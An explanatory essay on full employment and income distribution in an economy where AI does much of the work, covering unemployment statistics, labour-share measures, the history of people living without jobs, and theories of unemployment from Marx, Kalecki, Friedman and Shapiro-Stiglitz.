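# Full employment and income distribution when AI does much of the work

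## What does it mean to ask whether capitalism can sustain full employment?

Full employment means that nearly everyone who wants a job at going wages can find one soon. Many governments adopted it as a goal at the end of the Second World War, and economists have argued ever since about how close to it a market economy can stay. Progress in artificial intelligence has renewed the argument. If machines come to do much of the work, can an economy of private owners and wage earners still keep people in jobs, and if not, who gets the income?

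Economists may describe an economy as being at or near full employment even when many adults have no job. In the United States, the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), and some economists considered that full employment or very near it. About four in ten American adults had no job that month.

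### Who counts as working

Both figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which covers people aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and residents of institutions such as prisons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if, in the survey week, they did any paid work, ran their own business or farm, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family one. It counts people as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks (people waiting for recall from a layoff need not have looked). The labour force consists only of the employed and the unemployed.

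| US adults, November 2026 | Millions | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163.6 | 59.3% |
| Unemployed | 6.9 | 2.5% |
| Outside the labour force | 105.3 | 38.2% |
| All adults | 275.8 | 100% |

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force, not of all adults, that is unemployed, so 6.9 million out of 170.5 million gives 4.0 percent. The participation rate, which is the labour force as a share of all adults, was 61.8 percent. The employment rate, which US statisticians call the employment-population ratio, is the share of all adults who have a job, and it was 59.3 percent.

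That leaves 112 million adults in the non-working population, meaning everyone without paid work, whether unemployed, retired, studying, caring for someone at home, disabled or living on income from property. Only about 6 percent of them were officially unemployed.

The official sense is narrow. In November, 5.5 million people outside the labour force wanted a job but had not looked recently or could not start. Together with the unemployed, that makes 12.4 million people without jobs who wanted work. Another 4.5 million had part-time jobs but would have preferred full-time ones, and the bureau counts them as employed. Even on the widest count, about 100 million adults neither had a job nor wanted one.

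People who give up looking for work stop counting as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job. Something like this happened in the year to November 2026, when the unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent and the employment rate also fell, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent. An ageing population has a similar effect, so these figures alone are not evidence that AI is reducing employment. But if AI led people to retire early or stay longer in college, the employment rate would fall while the unemployment rate might hardly change.

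### What capitalism and full employment mean here

Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most firms, machines and land, firms produce for profit, and most people live on wages. Real economies are mixed. The US government runs schools and pays pensions, for example, but the country is still considered capitalist.

These features have usually occurred together, but they don't have to. If AI systems and robots did nearly all the work, private owners could still run firms for profit, but most people would no longer earn wages. Whether that still counted as capitalism would depend on whether the term is defined by wage labour or by private property. This part of the dispute is about definitions, and under either one the former wage earners would need something else to live on.

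Full employment does not require every adult to work. *Economics & Policy of Full Employment*, an older essay in the archive of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, allows for childhood, old age and the freedom not to work, and counts jobless people as unemployed only if they are able, willing and trying to find work. It is harder to decide how many people can be unemployed at any one time under full employment.

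The classic definition of full employment comes from the British economist William Beveridge's *Full Employment in a Free Society* (1944). He wanted there always to be more vacant jobs than unemployed people. The jobs had to pay fair wages and be of a kind and in a place that the unemployed could reasonably accept, so that anyone who lost one job would soon find another. He allowed for up to 3 percent unemployment. According to *Full employment definition*, by the Australian economist Bill Mitchell, this was one point for seasonal work, one for people between jobs and one for swings in foreign trade. The Nobel laureate William Vickrey, whom Mitchell also quotes, thought full employment probably meant 1 to 2 percent unemployment, with work at a living wage available within 48 hours.

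Central banks now define maximum employment in terms of inflation. The US Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) describes it as the highest level of employment that the economy can sustain while prices stay stable. The Fed has a 2 percent target for inflation but no numerical target for employment, on the grounds that the maximum can't be measured directly and changes for reasons largely outside monetary policy. Fernando Martin, an economist interviewed in the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026), points out that people retire, go back to school or become homemakers, and that immigration policy and technology change the size of the labour force. The nearest thing to an official number is the unemployment rate that Fed policymakers expect in the long run. Their median was 4.2 percent in March 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's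 *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* (2026).

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same economy. According to Mitchell, economists from the 1950s on stopped asking whether there were enough jobs and began asking how much unemployment was politically acceptable at a given rate of inflation. Unlike Beveridge's test, the inflation test helps a central bank judge how far extra spending can raise employment before it mostly raises prices.

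Michaillat and Saez (2022), in *$u^* = \sqrt{uv}$*, also use vacancies to define full employment. An unemployed person produces nothing, and a vacancy uses up the time of the people trying to fill it, so they measure waste as the unemployment rate $u$ plus the vacancy rate $v$. When one rises the other tends to fall, so that $u$ times $v$ stays roughly constant. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Full employment therefore occurs when there are as many jobseekers as vacancies, at an unemployment rate of $\sqrt{uv}$. This rate averaged 4.1 percent in the United States between 1930 and 2023, and actual unemployment was usually higher.

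American employers had 7.7 million openings in October 2026, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and 7.1 million people were unemployed. That meets Beveridge's condition on vacancies, though unemployment of 4.1 percent was above his 3 percent. The Michaillat and Saez rate, calculated from the same counts, was about 4.3 percent, so by their standard the labour market was very slightly tighter than full employment. But the result depends on who counts as a jobseeker. Another 6.0 million people wanted a job though they were not counted as unemployed. Including them, there were 13.1 million people for 7.7 million openings.

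None of these tests sets a minimum for the share of adults who work. A country where one adult in ten had a job and the other nine wanted none could pass them all. Full employment could therefore continue through a large decline in paid work, as long as people stopped wanting jobs as fast as jobs disappeared. That would depend a good deal on whether they had other income.

### Why there are several labour shares

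The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. Most of the rest is capital income, the profit, interest, dividends and rent that come from owning things. If machines replace workers on a large scale, the effect should show up in the labour share, among other measures, but published estimates of the share differ by ten percentage points.

The lowest of the common figures for workers' share of US income is 49.6 percent, for the third quarter of 2026, in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The figure is employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, the total of all income from production in the country. That total includes self-employed people's earnings, which do not count as pay, along with taxes on production, the wear and tear of buildings and machines, and the rent that homeowners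 in effect pay themselves.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* is part of the US productivity statistics, which are calculated differently. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that the bureau compares pay with the value added of nonfarm businesses alone, which leaves out government, and adds to pay an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour.

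Many economic models use a rounder and higher figure for labour's share, about 60 percent. An invented economy shows how the figures can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose total income is 100, of which employees get 50, self-employed people 9, the government 7 in sales taxes and the like, and owners of capital 34. Employees' pay is 50 percent of income. If we count two-thirds of self-employed earnings as pay for work and the rest as the return on their shops and tools, and leave out the taxes because they go to neither workers nor owners, labour gets 56 out of 93, or 60 percent. A model with only labour and capital needs some adjustment of this sort.

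Comparing the labour share over time makes sense only within one series. The two US series, which begin in 1929 and 1947, were both at or near record lows in 2026. A falling share does not necessarily mean falling pay. If output doubled while the labour share fell from 60 to 40 percent, workers as a group would still earn a third more.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether capitalism can sustain full employment with AI includes at least four others. The first is whether people have jobs, which employment and unemployment rates help measure. The second is what those jobs pay after inflation, since an economy could keep everyone busy at wages too low to live on. The third is whether firms can sell what people and machines produce, which depends on aggregate demand, the total spending of households, firms, government and foreigners. The fourth is who owns the machines. AI systems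 and robots that take over paid tasks amount to a non-human workforce, and the income they generate goes to their owners, who may be few or many.

The answers can differ, as they did in the United States in autumn 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, who judged the economy to be at or very near full employment because most people who wanted work had it. But hourly wages had risen 3.0 percent in a year while prices had risen 3.7 percent, so an average hour of work bought about 0.7 percent less (these wages exclude benefits such as health insurance, which may have moved differently). Firms had no general trouble selling their output, since the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. A boom in AI investment helped, so some of the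 spending came from companies rather than from households with wages. Labour's share of income was at or near its lowest on record, which left more for owners.

Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the same jobs report "shockingly weak". She was looking at how little hiring there was and how inflation had affected pay, whereas Weinberg was asking whether people who wanted jobs had them.

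The economist Branko Milanovic has defended the claim that an almost fully automated economy is incompatible with capitalism, because people without wages could not buy what the machines made. The opposing claim is that history shows people can live without wages, because capitalism has always had a large non-working population. These claims contradict each other less directly than they seem to, since someone can accept that 112 million American adults get by without a job today and still wonder who would support them if the other 164 million lost their wages too.

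## Who has lived without a job under capitalism, and on what income?

Many people have lived without paid work throughout the history of capitalism, but which groups do so has changed. In the United States in 1880, about a third of boys aged 10 to 15 worked, and so did more than three-quarters of men aged 65 and over. Census takers recorded very few wives as having a job. Today most wives have a job, and most children and old people don't.

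### Children

In 1820, children aged 15 and under made up 23 percent of manufacturing workers in the industrialising north-east of the United States and half the workers in the larger cotton mills, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples. In 1880, the first year with national figures, 32.5 percent of boys and 12.2 percent of girls aged 10 to 15 were in the labour force. In 1900 just over 18 percent of children that age had jobs, most of them on farms, according to Carleton College's *Proportions of Men, Women, and Children in Certain Occupation Groups*. By 1930 the rates had fallen to 6.4 percent for boys and 2.9 percent for girls.

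Working children generally handed their pay to their parents. In a US government survey of 1917 to 1919, this pay made up an average of 23 percent of income in families with working children. A family that took its children out of work still had to feed and clothe them, and its other income would have had to rise by about 30 percent to make up for the lost pay.

Whaples reports that most economic historians give rising incomes more credit than laws for the end of child labour. Carolyn Moehling found that work among 13-year-olds fell in states that set a minimum age of 14, but it also fell among 13-year-olds not covered by such a law. Schooling became more worthwhile too, and machines replaced children in some jobs. The first federal ban to survive in court passed in 1938, when most of the decline was over.

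Parents' wages replaced children's wages, and taxpayers paid for the schools. Today's count of 112 million Americans without paid work excludes children under 16.

### The old

The share of American men aged 65 and over in the labour force fell from 78 percent in 1880 to 43.5 percent in 1940 and 17.5 percent in 2000, according to Joanna Short's *Economic History of Retirement in the United States*. About half of the fall up to 1990 came before 1940, when the government paid the first Social Security pensions, so those pensions can't fully explain it. Short thinks the main cause was rising income, which let more people afford to stop working.

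Before that, a man who stopped work often depended on his family. Nearly half of retired men in 1880 lived with children or other relatives. Some parents promised an inheritance in exchange for care in old age, and when they handed over property early, the contract might specify how much food and firewood they would get. People with little property tended to keep working. In 1900, 84 percent of black men aged 65 and over were in the labour force, against 64 percent of white men, and Short suggests that low earnings had left many black men with too little to retire on.

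The federal government was already paying pensions on a large scale by then. From 1890 it offered one to Union veterans of the Civil War aged 65 and over, whether or not they still worked. About a fifth of all white men aged 55 and over received a Union Army pension in 1900. The average pension was about 30 percent of a labourer's income, and at its peak the programme took about 30 percent of the federal budget. The economic historian Dora Costa, whose work Short draws on, found that this income made veterans considerably more likely to retire.

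Britain's first state pension shows that whether people can stop working depends on how much income they receive. In 1901, 62 percent of British men over 65 were in the labour force, according to UK Parliament's *Working miracles*, and most households had too little saved for a long retirement. The pension Parliament introduced in 1908 paid 5 shillings a week to poor people over 70, well below the poverty lines of the time. In 1921 the employment rate of older men was still close to 60 percent.

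Social Security is much larger, and payroll taxes finance its pensions, so money goes from people with wages to people who no longer earn them. In 1990 it supplied 75 percent of the income of elderly households with less than $10,000 a year, and under 30 percent for those with $30,000 to $50,000, who had more from savings, private pensions and jobs. The long decline in older men's work ended in the 1980s. Since the early 1990s the average retirement age has risen by about three years, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Will the Average Retirement Age Keep Rising?*

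### Married women

Married women were entering the labour force while older men were leaving it. The figures below for married women come from Goldin (1986), *The Female Labor Force and American Economic Growth, 1890–1980*, and those for men come from Short.

| Share in the US labour force (percent) | 1890 | 1920 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 65 and over | 73.8 | 60.1 | 43.5 | 47.0 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 24.7 |
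| Married women | 4.6 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 50.1 |

In Britain in 1911, 10 percent of married women aged 25 to 44 were employed, compared with 70 percent of single and widowed women of the same age, according to the UK Parliament.

Most wives without a job lived on their husbands' wages, which was possible only where one wage could support a family. In 1890, 22.5 percent of non-white married women in the United States were in the labour force, compared with 2.5 percent of white married women. Goldin gives poverty as one reason for the higher employment of black women in her *Nobel Lecture* (2024). She also mentions that more black families lived on farms and that black communities may have attached less stigma to a wife's job.

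The early figures also leave out a lot of work. Before 1940, census takers asked for a person's occupation, so a wife who kept boarders, sewed at home for a manufacturer or worked on the family farm was usually recorded as a housewife. Goldin thinks the true rate in 1900 was several times the recorded 6 percent. City directories from around 1790 support her. They listed only heads of households, so wives did not appear in them until their husbands died, but 43 percent of widows were then listed with the husband's old occupation. Presumably these widows had been doing that work for years before their husbands died.

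Wives at home cooked, cleaned and raised children, so they and their husbands supported each other. They were non-working only in the sense that nobody paid them.

### Full employment with most wives at home

People often remember 1945 to 1973 as the age of full employment. In Australia, unemployment averaged under 1.5 percent and went above 2 percent only once, according to the magazine Inside Story. Yet in 1950 fewer than one in four married American women were in the labour force, and the share across western Europe and North America was roughly 20 to 25 percent, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *New Roles for Women*.

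Unemployment can fall enormously while the share of women in the labour force hardly changes. In Britain, women's participation rate was 34.2 percent in 1931, during the Depression, and 34.7 percent in 1951, when almost anyone who looked for work could find it, according to the Office for National Statistics.

US unemployment averaged 3.5 percent in 1969, when about 58 percent of adults had a job. In November 2026 unemployment was higher, at 4.0 percent, but 59.3 percent of adults had a job, even though a larger share had reached retirement age. The difference comes from more women having jobs. Between 1959 and 1979, the share of American women with a job rose from 43 to 55 percent, while the share of men fell from 85 to 79 percent, according to AEI's *America Is Still Working*.

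How full employment was depends partly on whether wives wanted jobs, because many employers would not hire them. Goldin's *Marriage Bars* (1988) describes rules under which employers refused to take on married women and dismissed women who married. At their height, the rules covered about three-quarters of local school boards and more than half of office workers. Employers largely dropped the rules in the 1950s, when turning workers away became expensive. In Britain, a 1965 government survey identified married women as the only major source of new recruits.

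*The Great Unemployment Fudge* (Coppola Comment, 2022) argues that post-war full employment was a myth, because millions of American women lost wartime jobs and never appeared in the unemployment figures. That seems too strong as a general claim, since some of these women probably preferred to be at home, though the statistics don't show how many. A wife who knew that no office would hire married women had little reason to look for work, so she wasn't counted as unemployed.

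### Owners

Some people have owned enough to live without a job. Landlords lived on rent, and people with money to lend lived on interest. The British government's main bonds, known as Consols, paid 2.5 percent a year in 1908, so a family with £5,000 of them received £125 a year. The 1908 old-age pension was £13 a year.

The money came from whoever used the property or owed the debt. Tenants paid the rent, firms paid dividends out of what their workers and machines produced, and taxpayers paid the interest on government bonds. Many of those taxpayers were wage earners, who paid duties on things like beer, tea and tobacco.

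Owners of this kind were a small group, but ownership became a common way to pay for part of a retirement. Short reports that the number of Americans with private pension coverage grew from 3.7 million in 1940 to 23 million in 1960, nearly 30 percent of the labour force. A pension fund holds shares and bonds, so its members receive capital income, though most of them earned their stake by working. Employers contributed money they might otherwise have paid as wages, and workers often added their own savings.

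### Paupers

People without a job, property, or a family able to support them depended on charity or the state. England's Poor Law, which Parliament put into its lasting form in 1601, required every parish to support those who had no other means. Parishes funded this with a property tax called the poor rate. George Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, has collected figures on the system.

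In 1803, 11.4 percent of the population of England and Wales received poor relief, at a cost of about 2.15 percent of national output. The average recipient got a little under a fifth of average income, though many received relief for only part of the year and earned wages for the rest. Spending peaked at about 2.7 percent of output around 1820.

In seventeenth-century England most recipients of parish relief were old people, orphans, or widows with young children. By the early nineteenth century many were men of working age, especially in the rural south and east, and a good number had jobs. In 1795 magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. If a household earned less, the parish made up the difference, whether or not the head of the household had a job. Other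 parishes paid allowances to labourers with four or more young children, or supported farm workers through the winter.

Property owners paid the tax, but they did not necessarily bear its whole cost, nor did the poor necessarily receive its whole benefit. Large farmers controlled many parish governments. They could lay off labourers in the slack season, leave them on relief until the harvest, and so pass part of their wage bill to the shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers who also paid the tax. The parish in effect kept a spare workforce for them, an arrangement that Karl Marx later treated as typical of capitalism in general.

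In 1834 Parliament changed the law to discourage able-bodied people from claiming poor relief. The new system relied on the workhouse, where people had to live to receive help, and real spending per head fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. Even so, the historian Lynn Lees estimates that about 10 percent of the population received relief each year between 1850 and 1870. In the 1870s local officials cut payments to people living in their own homes, and the number receiving them fell by a third in five years.

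By the end of the century most workers regarded relief as shameful, and many poor people would rather go hungry than accept its terms. In York in 1900, 3,451 people received relief at some point in the year, while the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree counted 7,230 living in the most severe poverty.

### Shorter hours

Paid work has also shrunk through shorter hours, while people kept their jobs. *The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) gives yearly hours per worker for 14 countries in Europe, North America and Australia. The average fell from 3,131 hours in 1870 to 2,132 in 1950, 1,874 in 1973 and 1,627 in 2000. That is a drop from about 60 hours a week to 31, averaged over all 52 weeks of the year. If people had still worked the hours of 1870, 52 workers could have supplied the hours that 100 supplied in 2000.

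A small part of the drop comes from a change in who is counted. The figures before 1950 cover full-time production workers outside farming, and the later ones cover all workers, including part-timers. Huberman and Minns compared the two measures for Denmark and found that they differed by 17 hours in 1950 and 161 hours in 2000.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, measure something slightly different, total hours divided by the population. These fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year over the long run, which halves them in about 150 years. Their explanation is that people chose to take some of their higher wages as free time. A rise in the hourly wage gives people a reason to work more, because each hour off now costs them more (economists call this the substitution effect). It also makes them richer, so they can afford more time off (the income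 effect). If the second is slightly stronger, hours fall slowly as wages grow. In their model, hours $h$ and the hourly wage $w$ follow roughly

$$h \propto w^{-\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is a small positive number.

According to *How much will you work in the future?* (Krusell 2016), labour productivity rose almost fourfold after the war in a group of rich countries, while hours fell by about 0.45 percent a year. Hours therefore fell by roughly 12 percent with each doubling of productivity, which makes $\nu$ a little under 0.2. A worker whose hourly wage doubled and who worked 12 percent less would still earn about three-quarters more. Krusell expects a 40-hour week to shrink to about 33 hours in 50 years if productivity keeps growing at its historical pace.

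The United States is the main exception. Hours per worker fell there from 2,008 in 1950 to 1,878 in 2000, but more women took jobs, so hours per person of working age showed no overall trend after the war. Krusell also points to tax cuts in the 1980s, stagnant pay that gave most workers no reason to cut their hours, and the baby boom, which increased the share of people of working age.

Individual choice explains only part of the fall in working hours. Huberman and Minns found that European hours fell faster before 1913 as more men got the vote. Belgium, for example, passed laws to shorten the working week after it gave the vote to all men in 1893. European governments and unions later secured paid holidays, and by 2000 German workers had about 42 days off a year, against 20 for Americans. The sharpest American fall, from 2,316 hours a year in 1929 to 1,756 in 1938, came during the Depression,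 when the government urged firms to share out scarce work.

In *Will the population become redundant?*, Skidelsky describes both shorter hours and retirement as a kind of voluntary redundancy that machines made affordable. Someone who works shorter hours because wages have risen still lives on their own earnings, but a retired person needs savings, a pension or support from a relative.

### What households live on now

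In the US national accounts for 2024, employees' pay and benefits made up about three-fifths of personal income. Interest, dividends and rent made up about a fifth, and government transfers nearly another fifth. Business owners and other self-employed people earned about 8 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent because the accounts then subtract the contributions that workers and employers pay into Social Security and similar programmes. Pay's share is larger here than the 49.6 percent figure for national income, partly because personal income leaves out the profits that companies keep.

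Transfers' share of personal income has roughly doubled since 1970, when it was less than a tenth. Most of the money now goes through Social Security and two health programmes, Medicare for the elderly and Medicaid for people on low incomes. These accounts count medical care as income even though the household never receives the cash. Congress created Medicare in 1965 and raised Social Security benefits by 13 percent in 1968, 15 percent in 1969 and 20 percent in 1972, a combined increase of 56 percent. An ageing population has added to the total since then.

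Large groups of people without jobs are normal under capitalism, and most of them have lived on other people's wages, through a parent, a husband or a payroll tax. Owners, who live on income from their property, are the clearest exception. English poor relief was also funded by a tax on property. Support from wages can fail when workers lose their wages. For example, many American union pensions paid retired members out of current income, without reserves, and failed in the Depression.

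## Does capitalism need some people to be out of work?

The English farmers who laid off labourers and left them on poor relief until the harvest benefited from having unemployed workers available. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx argued that employers in general benefit in this way, and that the growth of capitalism keeps producing unemployed workers. Later economists with very different politics also concluded that a market economy runs with some unemployment, though they disagree about why and how much.

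### Marx's reserve army

Marx divided capital into the part that buys machines, buildings and materials and the part that pays wages. Firms reinvest their profits, and as long as each new machine needs as many workers as the last one, the demand for workers grows as fast as capital. Sooner or later that demand outruns the supply of workers, and wages rise. Marx thought the rise could continue only while investment stayed profitable. If wages cut too far into profits, firms invest less, the demand for workers slackens and wages come down again.

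Firms can also respond to expensive labour by mechanising. Marx's example is Wiltshire in the 1850s, where farm wages rose from 7 to 8 shillings a week, farmers brought in more machinery, and there were soon too many labourers again. Workers displaced by machines join what Marx calls the industrial reserve army, the unemployed and underemployed. They compete for jobs, so people in work are less able to ask for more pay or refuse to work harder. They are also available when a boom comes and firms need more workers quickly. Wages rise as the reserve shrinks in booms and fall as it refills in slumps.

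This argument does not require employment to collapse. In one of Marx's examples, capital grows from £6,000 to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls from 50 to 20 percent. The wage bill still rises, from £3,000 to £3,600, but capital has to triple to raise it by a fifth. Before mechanisation, a 20 percent increase in capital would have been enough. Marx also expected the number of industrial workers to keep growing, but more slowly than output.

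Marx also made a stronger claim, that the reserve army and the number of paupers grow along with wealth, though he added that many circumstances modify this law. The record is mostly against it. The sociologist Vivek Chibber, in *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?*, points out that economic growth draws displaced workers back into jobs, and that unemployment has shown no long-run tendency to rise. Alexis Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, defends a version of Marx's claim in which surplus workers end up underemployed or in insecure work. In the US, the 4.5 million part-timers who want full-time work are under 3 percent of everyone with a job, but that count leaves out badly paid or insecure full-time jobs, which are a large part of what Moraitis means.

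### Kalecki and "the sack"

Marx describes what happens when nobody intervenes. By the 1940s most economists believed that governments could maintain full employment. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki asked why they might not do so.

Kalecki took the economics as more or less settled. A government can borrow money and spend it on schools, hospitals and roads, or on subsidies to consumers such as family allowances. This creates jobs directly, and creates more when people spend the new income. He argued that inflation was not a concern as long as the government stopped increasing its spending once it reached full employment.

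In the 1930s big business opposed job-creating government spending in the United States, in France, and in Germany before Hitler, even though profits also rise in a boom. One of the three reasons Kalecki gives is that governments that rely on private investment for jobs have to keep business confident, which gives business a good deal of control over policy. Business loses that control when a government can create jobs through its own spending.

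Business leaders also dislike what the government spends the money on. They fear that public investment could spread from schools and roads to industries that private firms own. They object to subsidising consumption because they believe people should earn their living, though Kalecki remarks that this principle is not applied to people with private means.

His last reason is discipline at work. If full employment were permanent, workers would no longer fear "the sack", and they would be more confident and strike more often. Kalecki doubted that this would cost employers much, since they could pass higher wages on in higher prices. He thought they valued discipline and political stability more than profits. In Nazi Germany, where big business accepted full employment, the regime kept discipline by suppressing trade unions and putting people in concentration camps.

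Chibber argues that employers don't want control over workers for its own sake. If they did, he says, they would install technology that increased control without raising output, and they don't. If he is right, employers should tolerate full employment wherever they can keep output and profits up in some other way.

Kalecki expected governments to spend in slumps and then cut their deficits in booms, under pressure from big business and from people living on interest, whose income loses value as prices rise. A new slump would follow, so full employment would last only briefly at the top of each boom. He called this a political business cycle and gave the American recession of 1937–38 as an example.

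Kalecki left open whether capitalism could sustain full employment. He thought it would need new institutions that reflected the greater power of workers, and that adapting in this way would be a fundamental reform. Toporowski (2023) argues in *Political Aspects of Full Employment in Retrospect* that Kalecki saw full employment as a transition to socialism. On either reading, the obstacle to full employment is political.

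### The natural rate of unemployment

The American economist Milton Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, explained unemployment without appealing to class conflict. He defined the natural rate of unemployment as the rate at which wages, after inflation, tend to grow at a pace the economy can sustain. The natural rate depends on how the labour market works, including how long people take to learn of vacancies and how costly it is for them to move.

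Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent and the central bank tries to hold unemployment at 3 percent (Friedman used 3 percent as his target, and the 5 is for illustration). It increases the money supply, and spending rises. Firms raise their prices faster than wages, so labour becomes cheaper and they hire more people. Workers accept the jobs because they judge the pay by the old prices. When they notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, firms have less reason to hire, and unemployment drifts back towards 5 percent. The central bank can bring it down again only by creating more inflation than people have come to expect, so keeping unemployment at 3 percent would require inflation to rise continually.

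Friedman guessed that the first effects last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades. He stressed that the natural rate can change, and thought that minimum wages and strong unions raise it while better information about vacancies lowers it. He also said that nobody knew how to estimate it accurately, and that there was no reason for it to be the rate at which jobseekers and vacancies are equal in number. His test of full employment therefore differs from Beveridge's and from Michaillat and Saez's.

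The Federal Reserve policymakers' long-run unemployment figure of 4.2 percent follows the same reasoning. At that rate, about 7 million Americans would be looking for work at any time, though many would be different people from one year to the next.

### Unemployment as a penalty

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), puts something close to Kalecki's point about the sack into a standard economic model. Employers can't fully observe how hard people work. If anyone who was fired could immediately get another job at the same pay, workers would lose nothing by being fired and have no reason to make an effort. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others, so that its workers have something to lose. Because all firms do this, none ends up paying more than the rest. But they hire fewer people at the higher wage, and the resulting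 unemployment makes losing a job costly.

In the model, workers weigh what they gain by slacking against what they risk. Let $w$ be the wage, $e$ the value a worker puts on avoiding the effort, and $\bar{w}$ the unemployment benefit. Employers catch and fire a slacker at a rate $q$ per year. People lose jobs for other reasons at a rate $b$ per year, and the unemployed find jobs at a rate $a$. People discount the future at a rate $r$.

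A slacker saves $e$ and runs a risk $q$ of losing the difference between the value of having a job, $V_E$, and the value of being unemployed, $V_U$. Workers make the effort only if

$$q\,(V_E - V_U) \ge e$$

A job is worth more than unemployment because it brings in $w - e$ instead of $\bar{w}$. The advantage lasts only until the worker loses the job or would have found one anyway, so

$$V_E - V_U = \frac{w - e - \bar{w}}{a + b + r}$$

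When unemployment is steady, as many people leave it as enter it. If $u$ is the unemployment rate, this means $a u = b(1-u)$, and therefore $a + b = b/u$. Putting these together gives the no-shirking condition:

$$w \ge \bar{w} + e + \frac{e}{q}\left(\frac{b}{u} + r\right)$$

The unemployment rate is in the denominator, so the wage needed to keep people working grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero. The table uses invented numbers. Avoiding effort is worth $5 an hour to the worker, the unemployment benefit is $5 an hour, employers take a year on average to catch a slacker, the average job lasts five years, and $r$ is 5 percent.

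| Unemployment rate | Average time to find a job | Hourly wage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 months | $20.25 |
| 5% | 3.2 months | $30.25 |
| 2% | 5 weeks | $60.25 |
| 1% | 18 days | $110.25 |
| 0.1% | 2 days | $1,010.25 |

Firms could not afford the wages at the bottom of the table, so unemployment settles, without anyone planning it, at a rate where they can afford the wage they need to pay. The unemployed would accept less, but employers don't believe they would work hard at the lower wage. In this model, higher unemployment benefits raise the required wage because they make dismissal less painful, and a government job guarantee would presumably do the same.

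Shapiro and Stiglitz thought the effect was significant mostly in lower-paid manual work, and they did not claim it was the main cause of unemployment. People who are dismissed can also lose their reputation, have to move to another town, or be left with skills that were useful only to their old firm. If these losses are large enough, people may work hard even at full employment.

### Low unemployment in practice

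Western Europe came close to testing these ideas after the Second World War. West Germany's unemployment rate fell from about 10 percent in 1950 to under 1 percent in the early 1960s, and Britain's was mostly between 1 and 2.5 percent for two decades. Output grew quickly in both countries, and there was no general breakdown of discipline at work. These cases suggest that capitalism needs little unemployment, if any.

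Friedman's theory is consistent with this only if the natural rate in those countries was very low. West German inflation averaged between 2 and 3 percent a year in the 1960s, without the acceleration he would have expected if the government had held unemployment below its natural rate for a decade. The natural rate could have been that low, since he thought it varied. But if economists can find out the natural rate only by watching inflation, the theory is a poor guide to how low unemployment can go.

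The figures fit the Shapiro-Stiglitz model only if getting fired hurt workers for some reason other than a long spell out of work, if employers were good at noticing workers who slacked off, or if few people lost their jobs. Any of these could have been true.

Marx's defenders can point out that employers could draw on people other than the unemployed. Marx counted farm workers about to move to the towns as a latent part of the reserve army, and millions of Europeans left farming in these years. West Germany took in refugees from the east until 1961 and recruited workers from Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. British employers turned to married women. All these people could ease a labour shortage without appearing in the unemployment figures, and they may have done part of what Marx thought the unemployed did.

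Full employment lasted longer than Kalecki had predicted, and economists lost interest in his article during the 1950s and 1960s. They returned to it in the 1970s, after a general strike in France in May 1968 and a wave of strikes in Italy in the autumn of 1969. Wages and prices were by then rising faster in much of Western Europe. This looks like the loss of discipline he described, about two decades later than he expected. But the sharp rise in oil prices in 1973 also pushed up inflation and unemployment, so it is hard to say how much workers' confidence contributed to the end of full employment.

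More recent American experience is mixed. Unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in December 2020 to under 4 percent a year later, after two large federal spending packages, which supports Kalecki's view that governments can create jobs by spending. Inflation then reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. By June 2023 it had fallen to 3.0 percent without a rise in unemployment, which was 3.6 percent in both months. This does not refute Friedman, because supply problems left over from the pandemic had eased in the meantime.

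During that recovery workers changed jobs often and won large raises. By 2026 unemployment was still low, but hourly pay was growing more slowly than prices. Firms were laying off few people and also hiring few. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this holds wages back.

The no-shirking condition gives one possible reason, though this is an inference from the model and not a finding about 2026. Workers' fear of dismissal depends on how long it would take to find another job, which the unemployment rate measures badly. With the numbers used in the table and unemployment at 4 percent, a dismissed worker needs two and a half months to find a job, and firms have to pay $35.25. If people lose jobs half as often at the same unemployment rate, the search takes five months and the required wage is only $22.75.

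### What changes when the workers are machines

All of these theories assume that firms need people. Robots and AI systems can fail and need supervision, but they work without the threat of being replaced, so firms don't have to keep other machines idle as a threat. The larger the share of output that machines produce, the less employers depend on unemployment to discipline workers.

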